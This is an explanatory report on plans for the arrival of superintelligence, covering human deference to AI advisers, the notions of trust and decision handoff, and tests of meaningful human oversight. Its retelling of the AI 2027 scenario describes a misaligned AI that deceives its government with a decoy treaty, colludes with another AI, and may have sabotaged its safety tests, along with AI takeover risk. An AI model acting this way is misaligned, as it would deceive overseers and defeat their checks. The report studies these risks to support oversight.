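# Human deliberation and deference to superintelligent advisers in plans for the AI transition

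## Plans for the arrival of superintelligence and the questions they leave to AI

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. No publicly known system fits that description, but several of the world's largest companies are trying to build one. A transition plan is a proposal for how people and institutions should act while companies develop and introduce such systems. It might cover what governments should regulate, which dangers to prepare for, and which decisions can wait. In several plans published since 2024, researchers also expect AI to answer some of these questions, first through tools that help people reason and forecast, and later as an adviser far more capable than the people it advises.

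Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend it to have. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs when AI systems do AI research, so that each generation helps produce a more capable one. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved in November with the help of AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

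Much of the thinking about what to leave to AI comes from Forethought, a small non-profit research company in Oxford. According to its *About us* page, Forethought studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI and is funded by donations from private individuals. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded the group, which began work in mid-2024 and launched publicly in March 2025. MacAskill is a moral philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Forethought promised its researchers in the launch announcement that there would be no "party line", and they do disagree in print, so one researcher's view is not necessarily the organisation's. Forethought says on its *Donate* page that its research has fed into AI companies' plans, a claim it has an interest in making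 to potential donors.

### A century of progress in a decade

The urgency in Forethought's work comes from a forecast that AI could greatly speed up technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably produce a hundred years' worth of progress in under ten years. This period would begin soon after AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined, which they think is likely to happen within two decades and could happen within a few years.

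The argument compares the growth rates of human and AI research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models has grown about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could let developers run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year, a growth rate some 600 times the human one. This has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small share of it, but once AI does half, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

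More effort does not buy progress one for one, though. Easy discoveries come first, so later ones take more work, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, the level of technology. On the right, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. Because $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. $\beta$ sets how quickly discovery gets harder as technology advances. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 2.4$, values from earlier economic research, achieving a century of technological progress in a decade requires research effort to rise roughly 600-fold, or to double about once a year. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort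 grows fivefold a year. Over a decade, that is about a ten-million-fold increase, which under the equation produces more than three hundred years of progress.

The best reason for doubt is that research also needs laboratories, machines and time. More thinking does not make human drug trials finish sooner, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that run on simulation could account for much of it, and that abundant thought would get far more out of each experiment. To be safe, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, still well short of ten million. But they concede more in a footnote than in the main text. If extra researchers help only logarithmically, because what remains is mostly experiments that must run one after another, the ten-million-fold increase brings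 growth to only a little above ten times today's rate, even before allowing for discovery getting harder. They write that the case then "no longer seems clear".

So the forecast depends heavily on how far thinking can replace physical work, which nobody has yet been able to measure at this scale. MacAskill also told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in an interview about the paper, that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, do not share many of his views. Their disagreement now carries less weight, because Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. However, those forecasts were only about AI, and rapid progress in AI does not yet mean rapid progress in medicine or energy.

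MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people would not speed up to match the pace of change. They ask the reader to imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later thought that a 24-hour deadline would have pushed the American side onto a different and much riskier course. The effect would be the same if events kept their historical pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

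### Challenges that will not wait

In such a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid series of "grand challenges". They define these as developments whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from painless human extinction to the best that a perfectly motivated and cooperative civilisation could achieve. The challenges include AI systems that escape human control, new weapons of mass destruction, a seizure of power by whoever commands the AI, technologies that would let a regime fix its values in place indefinitely, the moral status of digital minds, and the ownership of resources in space.

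Many people who expect superintelligence think all of these challenges depend on alignment. They expect humanity to lose control permanently if alignment fails, and aligned superintelligence to deal with everything else if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper against this all-or-nothing view, though they do not reject it outright. MacAskill said in the 80,000 Hours interview that leaving problems to aligned superintelligence would work "in many cases, but not in all", and the useful part of the argument is its account of which cases are exceptions.

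Some challenges simply come too soon. A model well short of superintelligence might help someone to build a pathogen, and at that moment there would be no superintelligence to consult. In other cases the problem comes late but the chance to solve it comes early. Slow institutions need a long lead time if they are to change at all. Early laws and habits set precedents. And people who do not yet know who will end up with the most powerful AI have a reason to agree on sharing power, a reason that disappears once the winner is known. (Philosophers call this kind of useful ignorance a veil of ignorance, after John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose without knowing their own place in society.)

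The remaining exceptions concern superintelligent assistance itself, because what people do beforehand affects how soon it becomes available, how good it is, and who gets to use it. No later adviser can change who used it first, and an aligned adviser that serves one government or company may solve that client's problems and make everyone else's worse.

These are good reasons for people to do some work before superintelligence arrives, but they give little guidance on how much people should decide afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even with superintelligent advisers, the speed of human thought and institutional timetables would still limit how quickly good decisions could be made. MacAskill expects the delay to be uneven. Companies might move quickly to AI management, while governments hold back over data privacy, procurement rules and the legitimacy of handing political power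 to a machine. He concludes that people should learn to rely on AI advice sooner and more nimbly, and the paper accordingly recommends building AI tools for collective decision-making before the intelligence explosion starts. Someone who wanted faster decisions could instead conclude from the same premise that people should be taken out of the process.

### From the long reflection to viatopia

A plan also needs a goal. By 2018 MacAskill was describing a "long reflection", an idea that he and the philosopher Toby Ord both promoted. MacAskill later restated it as a stable state of the world in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates the nature of the good life until it has worked out what the most flourishing society would be. Humanity would make itself safe first, and postpone irreversible choices until it had thought about what it values.

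In 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader idea, viatopia, in its place. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, his essay for Forethought's newsletter, defines a viatopia as an intermediate stage in which society is already on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would contain. He compares it to the position of a teenager who does not know what to do in life but knows that an education will keep options open. He contrasts this approach with two older ones. Utopians pick an ideal society and aim at it, and MacAskill thinks their record is bad enough to put anyone off. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problem and then the next, which he finds inadequate when many huge problems arrive together and someone has to rank them.

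A footnote defines viatopia precisely. A "best feasible outcome" is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, and a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching 90 and a 40% chance of ending at 0 qualifies, because its expected value is 54. A society certain to reach 40 is safer but does not qualify, because its expected value is below 50.

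The long reflection is now one proposal for what a viatopia could look like. MacAskill mentions another, Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals and people can move freely between them, without needing a worldwide debate. He also drops the assumption that reflection must be long, since superintelligence could do so much thinking so quickly. Both ideas leave the choice of a final future until later, but viatopia, the newer one, also leaves open how to get there.

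In the long reflection, people do the reflecting and debating, but the formal definition of viatopia mentions only a society's prospects. A society whose citizens argue their way to good values could meet it, and so could one in which a trustworthy AI system works out the answer and the citizens accept it. MacAskill's own sketch leans towards the first kind. Alongside material abundance and a low risk of catastrophe, he lists people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and collective deliberation in which the better arguments win, though he calls the list provisional. He also leaves room for the view that a future reached by a bad process cannot be near-best, but the definition does not require that view.

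### Punting

Punting a question means leaving it for later, when more capable AI can help answer it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against punting everything. But in *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026), who have all written research for Forethought, argue that people who work on AI strategy punt too little.

They argue that there are more open questions than researchers have time for, and that at some point AI assistance and wider public attention will multiply the capacity to work on them. One researcher's work today on a question that everyone will later be studying would then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless somebody needed the answer sooner or the work made the AI assistance arrive earlier or turn out better. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on what people need to understand over the next few years and ruthlessly exclude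 the rest.

They define the early period as ending a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, which allows time for the new capacity to produce results. Their "eyeballed guess" is that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Counting from publication in February 2026, that means around 2031, but it could be as early as the second half of 2027 or as late as 2041. They expect the period to end before superintelligence arrives, except in scenarios where AI improves extremely abruptly.

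Vaintrob and colleagues presume that work on problems from a later stage should wait unless there is a positive reason to do it now. They think the design of a legal system in which people coexist with superintelligent agents can wait, but not the design of rules for weaker systems. Work on coups that only very strong AI would make possible can mostly wait too, but someone has to find out now which checks and balances will stop working as AI spreads through government and the economy. They also include conceptual work among the things to do now, because AI may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before it gets good at devising new ones. And they advise spending a little effort even on questions that seem safe to postpone, in case that judgement is wrong.

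The two papers partly conflict on space. MacAskill and Moorhouse want an early start on the legal framework for claims to resources beyond Earth. Vaintrob and colleagues would leave the division of galaxies to people with much better AI advice, though they would allow some work on concepts and coalitions before then. The disagreement is about whether the first precedents will be set before that advice is available.

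### What a later answer does to the value of an early one

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post, Toby Ord agreed with the argument provided that one knows the AI help will come, but he did not think anybody knows that. An intelligence explosion might happen inside a company that never does this kind of research, AI might improve more slowly at the thinking that strategy requires, or the answer might be needed sooner than people expected.

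His calculation is short. Let $V$ be the value of working on a late-stage question now if no extra help ever comes, and let $p$ be the probability that more than 100 times as much work gets done in time. If that happens, today's contribution keeps less than a hundredth of its value. The expected value of the work is then at most

$$(1-p)\,V + p\,\frac{V}{100}$$

At $p = 50\%$ this comes to about $0.505V$, so the prospect of AI help roughly halves the value of working now. At 90% it comes to about $0.109V$, close to a tenfold cut. Ord considers a factor of two small in this line of work, because the best project in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best in another and would still be ahead after its value was halved. He therefore treats the chance of later help as one consideration to weigh, not as grounds for ruling projects out.

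Ord then applied the same reasoning to a whole field. If returns to research are logarithmic, the value of one more unit of work on a topic is inversely proportional to the amount already done, $W$. The best allocation equalises the expected value of the next unit across topics. For equally important topics, this means making $(1-p)/W$ equal, where $p$ is the chance of later help, so each topic should get work in proportion to $1-p$. Three such topics with chances of 0%, 50% and 90% would get about 62%, 31% and 6% of the effort, so more than a third would go to questions that the post would presume against. Ord noted that he had assumed either overwhelming help or none, and that he was unsure how best to relax that assumption.

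Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying for the authors, accepted the mathematics but questioned the framing. He argued that work on a puntable question is useful in worlds where no timely help comes, so researchers should picture those worlds specifically and ask how much they could achieve there. If the work matters twice as much in such worlds as the ordinary estimate suggests, a 50% chance of help leaves its value unchanged; if it matters half as much, its value falls to a quarter of the estimate. Cotton-Barratt said he did not know which case was closer to the truth. He thought those worlds would go worse overall, but that would be consistent with effort there being either unusually valuable or mostly wasted.

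He also doubted that 90% was the upper limit. He suggested that a sensible person before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. He regards timely AI help as the default scenario and would commit part of the field's effort to it, but not all.

Ord conceded the point about conditioning but maintained his point about probability. He thought a few questions might merit more than 90%, but that there are too many ways for the help to fail. Outside researchers might not have access to the best tools. Ideas take time to spread, so the analysis may have to be ready long before the decision. AI might also advance much faster in engineering than in its philosophical and conceptual abilities.

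The last of these seems the hardest to answer, and it remains open despite the progress of 2026. AI's most striking results have come in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line, but there is no comparable way to check an essay on how to share power. Strategic research could therefore grow a hundredfold in quantity without a hundredfold increase in research that anyone has good reason to believe. Vaintrob and colleagues recognise this danger and want early systems to help with the research instead of burying it in "convincing-seeming slop". Ord and Cotton-Barratt differ less on how to respond to the uncertainty than on the probabilities, since both think it could be worth acting to make good AI help arrive in time. That aim is also the main reason for building tools for reasoning and forecasting now.

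Their exchange is about how researchers should spend the next few years, and it leaves everybody else's position open. One commenter on the post said that so much hope now rests on passing the research to future AIs that Forethought might do better to stop working on strategy and focus on making the handover go well. Under MacAskill's essay on viatopia, another reader asked whether a safe and aligned superintelligence would be vastly better suited than humans to answering such questions. If so, postponing a question may mean leaving the decision to AI, because people may be unable to do anything but agree with the answer. This raises the question of what people would still decide under plans that rely on AI for answers.

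## Advice, deference and handing over decisions

People who postpone a question until better AI can help with it have not yet settled what kind of help they want. They might weigh the AI's arguments and choose for themselves, or they might approve whatever it recommends. People ordinarily call both "taking advice", so it helps to have separate terms for them.

To take advice is to hear an adviser's reasons and judge them. To defer is to accept the adviser's conclusion because the adviser holds it, without judging the reasons. To delegate is to deliberately give someone else a decision, usually within limits and with a right to take it back. To ratify is to approve something formally when one's judgement makes no difference to the outcome. A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could seize control or do grave harm if they chose to. In a decision handoff, AI systems actually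 make the decisions, even if a person still formally approves them. The table below illustrates all six with examples of a home buyer and a president.

| | Everyday | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Taking advice | The buyer asks an AI system to compare two mortgages, follows the comparison, and picks the dearer one because it is more flexible. | The president asks for the case for and against an arms treaty, weighs it, and decides to sign. |
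| Deferring | The buyer cannot follow the calculation, but believes the fixed rate will cost less because that is the system's answer. | The president cannot assess the inspection technology, but believes it works because that is the system's conclusion. |
| Delegating | The buyer tells the system to apply for any mortgage under £1,200 a month. | The president lets the system settle the timetable for inspections, within set limits. |
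| Ratifying | The buyer signs the application unread. | The president signs the treaty the system negotiated, and would have signed any other version. |
| Trust handoff | The buyer gives the system access to a bank account that it could empty. | The government has the system guard a weapons network that it could take over. |
| Decision handoff | The system picks the house, the loan and the moving date, and the buyer goes along with all of it. | The system in effect runs foreign policy, and officials approve what it proposes. |

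Deference concerns belief, while delegation concerns action, so either can happen without the other. A patient may accept a surgeon's estimate of the risk without understanding it, and still refuse the operation. A busy manager may let an assistant choose the restaurant even though the assistant's taste is no better. Ratification is a single approval, whereas a decision handoff covers a series of decisions and may involve no approval. Unlike delegation, a handoff can also happen without anyone intending it.

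AI-safety researchers often use "defer" in a much broader sense. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, it means having AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside risks, and make the strategic decisions. That is close to a complete decision handoff, although Redwood wants people to keep control of longer-run decisions about values, such as how Earth should be governed.

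### Two kinds of handoff

The distinction between handing off trust and handing off decisions comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. He drew it in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026), a rough draft he posted online for feedback. Each kind of handoff has a small version and a big one.

Both of his small-scale examples come from programming. In a small trust handoff, a programmer has Claude write most of a codebase. The programmer knows from Anthropic's own tests that the model could have inserted security holes without anyone noticing, but trusts that it probably did not. In a small decision handoff, the programmer gives Claude a general goal and accepts whatever it suggests, unless the suggestion is so obviously insane that the programmer can tell in two seconds.

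*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes large-scale versions of both handoffs at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The trust handoff comes in September 2027, when OpenBrain gives a system called Agent-4 the job of designing and aligning its own successor. Agent-4 runs as many thousands of copies, is better than any human at coding and hacking, and has helped to build the security of the network it runs on. It seems loyal, but if it is not, the whole world could plausibly end up under its control. The decision handoff comes in July 2028, in a branch of the story where the company has replaced Agent-4 with safer models. A superintelligence called Safer-4, which has orders to obey an Oversight Committee of executives and officials, negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever members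 objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree, so objecting had only wasted time.

By Kokotajlo's test, people can hand off decisions to an AI even if it would not overrule anybody. He compares this to a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the Vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

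He expects big trust handoffs to come before big decision handoffs, possibly long before. In principle, AI systems could make all the important decisions while guarded so tightly that they could never seize power, but he finds this hard to imagine. The reverse order is easy to picture, with politicians and chief executives still arguing and giving orders, and the AI obeying them although it could stop at any time. He also thinks a trustworthy system might be the wrong one to put in charge. A charity's board may be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist being fired, and still reject the candidate for having different values from the board's or a greater appetite for risk.

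The committee in Kokotajlo's retelling is more passive than the one in the original scenario, and the story about its past objections is his later addition. In *AI 2027*, the same government makes a real choice in February 2028. Safer-3, which already outperforms top experts at nearly every intellectual task, lays out the options of doing nothing, racing China or making a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee and chooses to race. An outsider would have had to study the President to predict that choice. By the June summit, some American delegates wear earpieces for Safer-4's advice, and the AIs steer the talks on both sides while the people perform the formalities. After the treaty, the committee still votes to keep the presidential election fair by giving both candidates much the same AI help. This government has handed over its diplomacy but still decides how to run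 its elections, so it makes more sense to ask who decides a particular matter than whether "the handoff" has happened.

### Deciding from an AI's briefings

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested a further component, "epistemic handoff". The commenter wrote that if a president makes every decision himself but bases them all on Agent-4's briefings and analyses, it "starts to feel a lot like decision handoff in disguise".

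*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) recounts how the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore gain real authority while managers keep the power to sign off. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) applies a similar idea, "epistemic delegation", to commercial platforms that collect and rank military data. Somebody has to decide which threats appear on the screen as urgent before an officer authorises a strike. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. A president whose staff are all human could then still receive an AI's opinions through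 them.

*AI 2027* contains a good example that the commenter did not mention. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. It secretly bargains with Safer-4 for a share of the resources in space, and the two systems draw up a decoy treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only the decoy story. Both governments approve. The Chinese leaders had tried to check their adviser by having older models run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 had passed. American diplomats suggest that it might have sabotaged the tests, since it had been in charge of security across China's data centres, but by then the Chinese have no way to find out. They still decide for themselves whether to sign, but DeepCent-2 can control the evidence they rely on.

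Leaders have always relied on briefings from other people, so relying on briefings cannot by itself amount to an epistemic handoff. A president whose departments disagree can compare their advice and can also check it against newspapers. The danger comes when one AI system, or many copies of it, supplies the briefing, the second opinion and the check on both.

### What an outsider can and cannot tell

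Kokotajlo's test works well for the Vizier but less well for an AI that faithfully does what people want. Suppose ministers have firm aims for a trade agreement but no view on its 400 clauses, and an AI system works out which wording of each clause would serve those aims best. An outsider who wants to predict the clauses should study the system, because the ministers could not tell him what they will be. By Kokotajlo's test this is a decision handoff, just as it would be if the system had its own aims and the ministers approved whatever it proposed.

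Kokotajlo could reply that in the faithful case the outsider is inferring the ministers' wishes from the system, rather than ignoring the ministers. That seems right, but the outsider would then have to know why the system prefers the clauses it does, and the outsider can predict correctly without knowing this. Similarly, reading a lawyer's draft is the best way to predict what the client will argue in court, whether the client dictated every point or has never seen the draft.

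*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes deciding what one wants. On this account, people can have control at one level and lose it at another. In these terms, the ministers in the faithful case have given up control of the clauses but kept control of the aims, at least for as long as they can still revise them.

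The difference also matters to anyone measuring handoff by counting approvals. In an example invented for this report, three hospital boards, in Ashby, Brook and Carlow, each receive 100 spending recommendations from an AI system and approve 99 of them.

The Ashby members understand the proposals and would spot a bad one, but the system anticipates their priorities so well that they rarely need to refuse. The Brook members cannot follow the analysis and approve proposals because they have no grounds to refuse. They refused only once, when a page was missing. The Carlow members often object, and the system has persuaded them every time except once, when the meeting ran out of time.

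The records are identical, so suppose that something changes. Each board comes to care much more about patients in remote villages. At Ashby the spending shifts, either because the system learns of the change or because the board starts refusing proposals that neglect the villages. At Brook it shifts only if the system adjusts of its own accord, and if it does not, nobody on the board will notice. The Carlow members object more than before and then give way, so the money goes where it would have gone anyway. Now suppose instead that an auditor plants 20 proposals that are bad by the board's own standards, and has the system defend them. The refusals might look like this:

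| | Ashby | Brook | Carlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals out of 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Effect on spending if the board's priorities change | It shifts | It shifts only if the system adjusts | None |
| Refusals of 20 planted bad proposals | 17 | 1 | 1 |

If Brook's system is faithful, the board's values still shape the spending but its judgement contributes nothing, which puts the board in the same position as the ministers. Carlow is the hardest case to assess from outside, because its minutes would look the same if the board had learned something from good arguments. The main question is whether the system could have persuaded the members to make the opposite recommendation just as easily. Safer-4's committee has a record like Carlow's. Kokotajlo writes that its members eventually agreed they had been wrong, but this does not show whether the merits persuaded them or Safer-4 could have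 persuaded them of anything.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI companies to list the decisions they will always keep in human hands, such as approving large training runs or internal deployments. They suggest planting deliberately flawed AI proposals among these decisions and reporting the share that staff override. The US Transportation Security Administration already runs a similar test, projecting fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images to see how often the screeners spot them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate how well people do in normal work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

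A further limit, which seems more serious, is that somebody has to know the planted proposal is bad. That is easy for code with a deliberate security hole, but a grand strategy is often hard to check, meaning that people cannot reliably judge its quality even after seeing the result. Nobody can therefore plant a subtly bad strategy with much confidence that it is bad. This makes the test weakest on the kind of question where reviewers are most likely to be ratifying.

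### Meaningful human control

Philosophers had arrived at a similar test earlier, through the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and several governments wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", so that people, not computers, would remain in control of lethal decisions and morally responsible for them. The phrase had no agreed meaning, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but has neither the information nor the options to control anything. They propose that a system must meet two conditions.

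Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one of their conditions tracking, a term they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if the belief would have changed had the facts been different. They apply this to both facts and moral reasons. A system should register children at a target if, and only if, they are there, and it should behave differently if the relevant people's moral reasons were different. Their example of the danger of good results without tracking is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

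The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both requirements. If the programmers know the machine's limits but think responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails it to a manipulated or brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons.

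The tracking condition supports the same verdicts on the three boards as the change of priorities did. Carlow's spending does not track the members' reasons. Brook's may track them if the system is faithful, but the tracing condition also requires that someone understand the system well enough to answer for it.

Still, people can have meaningful control over a system without making the decisions themselves. The relevant reasons can belong to designers or legislators, so a system might be under meaningful human control even if the board named on the approval contributes nothing. People also don't have to exercise that control at the moment of action. Airline pilots defer by default to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, and they are supposed to have checked beforehand, or had others check, that they can rely on it. *Epistemic Deference to AI*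 (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for AI advice more generally, in which people accept the advice by default where the system has proved reliable and someone is ready to step in.

A superintelligence would make tracing difficult. By the time Safer-4 arrives in *AI 2027*, AI systems have written most of the case for its safety, and OpenBrain's technical staff are taking lessons from the AIs as the research moves further beyond their understanding. If nobody can understand what Safer-4 is capable of, then on a strict reading it is outside meaningful human control, even if it faithfully does what people want. One could relax the condition to require only that someone understands the system's aims and limits. People would then need good grounds for their beliefs about those aims, and whether they could have such grounds is a separate problem.

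### Whether the concepts are too vague

Onni, the most persistent critic in the comments under Kokotajlo's post, found both kinds of handoff vaguely defined and in a loose sense "unfalsifiable". Onni asked whether having a network of diverse AI systems monitor one another counts as a trust handoff. Kokotajlo had written that humanity might ideally avoid ever handing off trust by having AI systems watch one another, but he had also placed such a network at one end of the spectrum of trust handoff, since people would be helpless if all the systems colluded.

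The ambiguity could confuse an argument. Someone might claim that a very risky handoff is inevitable, retreat when challenged to the much weaker claim that AI systems running the economy could take over if they all suddenly coordinated, and then return to the original claim without noticing. Onni also pointed out that people are already in this position with each other. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, but it would be odd to say that the shareholders have "handed off trust". Onni doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt clearly like handing off trust.

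Kokotajlo had already written that both handoffs are spectra and that he treats them as yes-or-no events only for ease of communication. He replied that the comparison with workers left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal, and he asked for better terms. He agreed that it would be nice if the concepts were easier to measure, but he did not accept that they are unfalsifiable. When he objects that a plan hands off to AI too early, he expects people to reply that humans will still make all the important decisions. He said he wants the concepts because the phrase "handing off trust" makes it clear that this reply does not answer his objection.

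Onni then explained that "unfalsifiable" meant nobody can show that a prediction of a trust handoff by a certain date was wrong unless someone defines what counts as a handoff. Onni would rather discuss how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks and balances are, and whether power sits with one AI or many competing ones.

The point about dates is correct, and people close to Kokotajlo partly concede it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a supplement to the AI Futures Project's next scenario, says there may be no clear handoff point. Its sources expect companies to hand off without deciding to, as people become too slow to follow developments. Definitions of a complete handoff also differ. Pistillo and colleagues consider handoff complete when no human direction, execution, review or authorisation remains in AI research. By Kokotajlo's test, a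 company could have handed over every decision even if its staff still formally approved them.

Decision handoff is easier to turn into a testable claim than trust handoff. "Decision handoff by 2029" is too vague to bet on, but "by 2029 this committee will override fewer than a fifth of planted bad proposals" could turn out false. Trust handoff depends on what AI systems could do if they tried, which nobody wants to find out by experiment. Tests of dangerous abilities give partial evidence about a single model. For a whole economy, what matters is how many separate systems would have to act together, and here the comparison with workers supports Kokotajlo's argument as well as Onni's. Shareholders can feel secure partly because millions of employees have different interests and would find it hard to conspire, but thousands of copies of one model may not have those limitations.

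### Conditions for a genuine decision

Much of what a real decider needs is already in the literature on oversight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override a recommendation or escalate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. These are things that the approver must have. But the Carlow board could have all the papers, all the time and every right to refuse, and its approval would still make no difference, so the list should also cover what the outcome depends on. A person or group genuinely decides a matter to the extent that:

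1. if their values were different, the outcome would be different;
2. if a recommendation were bad by their own standards, they would probably notice and refuse it, even after hearing the adviser defend it;
3. they can get evidence, objections and further options from sources that the adviser does not control;
4. they have the time and the practical ability to refuse, and a refusal takes effect;
5. they understand what they are approving well enough to answer for it.

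Each condition is a matter of degree and applies to one decision at a time. None of them rules out deferring on particular points. For example, a patient who takes a surgeon's estimate of the risk on trust can still make the decision herself, provided she could ask another surgeon and her own attitude to the risk determines whether the operation goes ahead.

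## Proposed AI tools for reasoning, forecasting and strategy

People who want to decide for themselves, even with a far more capable adviser, need evidence from sources outside the adviser's control and a way to notice bad advice. Several researchers have proposed providing both through "AI for epistemics", their name for AI tools that help people find out what is true and decide what to do. The proposals range from a browser widget that shows how often a pundit has been right to an assistant that steps in before someone sends an angry email.

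### The proposals from 2024 to 2026

In *Project ideas* (2024), an early list of projects, Lukas Finnveden argued that AI could investigate difficult questions much more cheaply than people can. He also argued that researchers could test an AI's methods by training a model only on data from before a certain date, asking it what happened next, and seeing which ways of reasoning lead to right answers. They cannot test human experts this way, because experts can't forget what they know about recent events.

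Finnveden saw reasons to start work on such tools early. AI may get good at creating dangerous technologies before it gets good at advising on them, because engineers soon find out whether a machine works, while an adviser may never find out whether a policy was right. Trust in AI methods also takes a long time to earn, and may be easier to earn before anyone knows which side of a controversy the methods will support. One of his suggestions was a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to advise on policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which made the US Congress less dependent on information from the President's budget office.

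Finnveden's second piece, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), separates work that makes AI better at reaching the truth from work that helps its findings spread and earn the right amount of trust. He wrote mostly about AI's abilities but considered trust no less important. He wanted AI to become better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, and to improve faster at understanding the world than at building new technology. He also thought his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, since hardly any powerful people want a takeover and most of the danger comes from their mistakes. That estimate assumes that leaders who saw the danger clearly could also act on it, which competition between companies or countries might prevent.

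Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, turned such lists into a strategy for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. They wanted people to speed up AI applications that help with reasoning, with coordination, or with particular dangers such as engineered pandemics. Their main argument is that a small speed-up can matter a lot if it makes a tool arrive before the danger it manages. Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive in month 20. Speeding up the tool for managing it by three months achieves much more if the tool was due in month 22 than in month 32, because the tool then arrives first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect to gain only weeks or months on the most commercially attractive applications but possibly years on neglected ones, so their argument is strongest for tools that companies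 have little reason to build. They guessed that around 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on this, but gave no calculation for the figure.

The most concrete designs are in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. It covers 19 technologies: 13 help people reason, and six help groups bargain, settle disputes or check that others are keeping an agreement. Forethought expects some of the eventual products to look quite different from the sketches. The series groups the tools by setting, but sorting them by whether they supply evidence, check claims, recommend something or intervene in what the user is doing helps show what a person would still decide.

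### Supplying evidence

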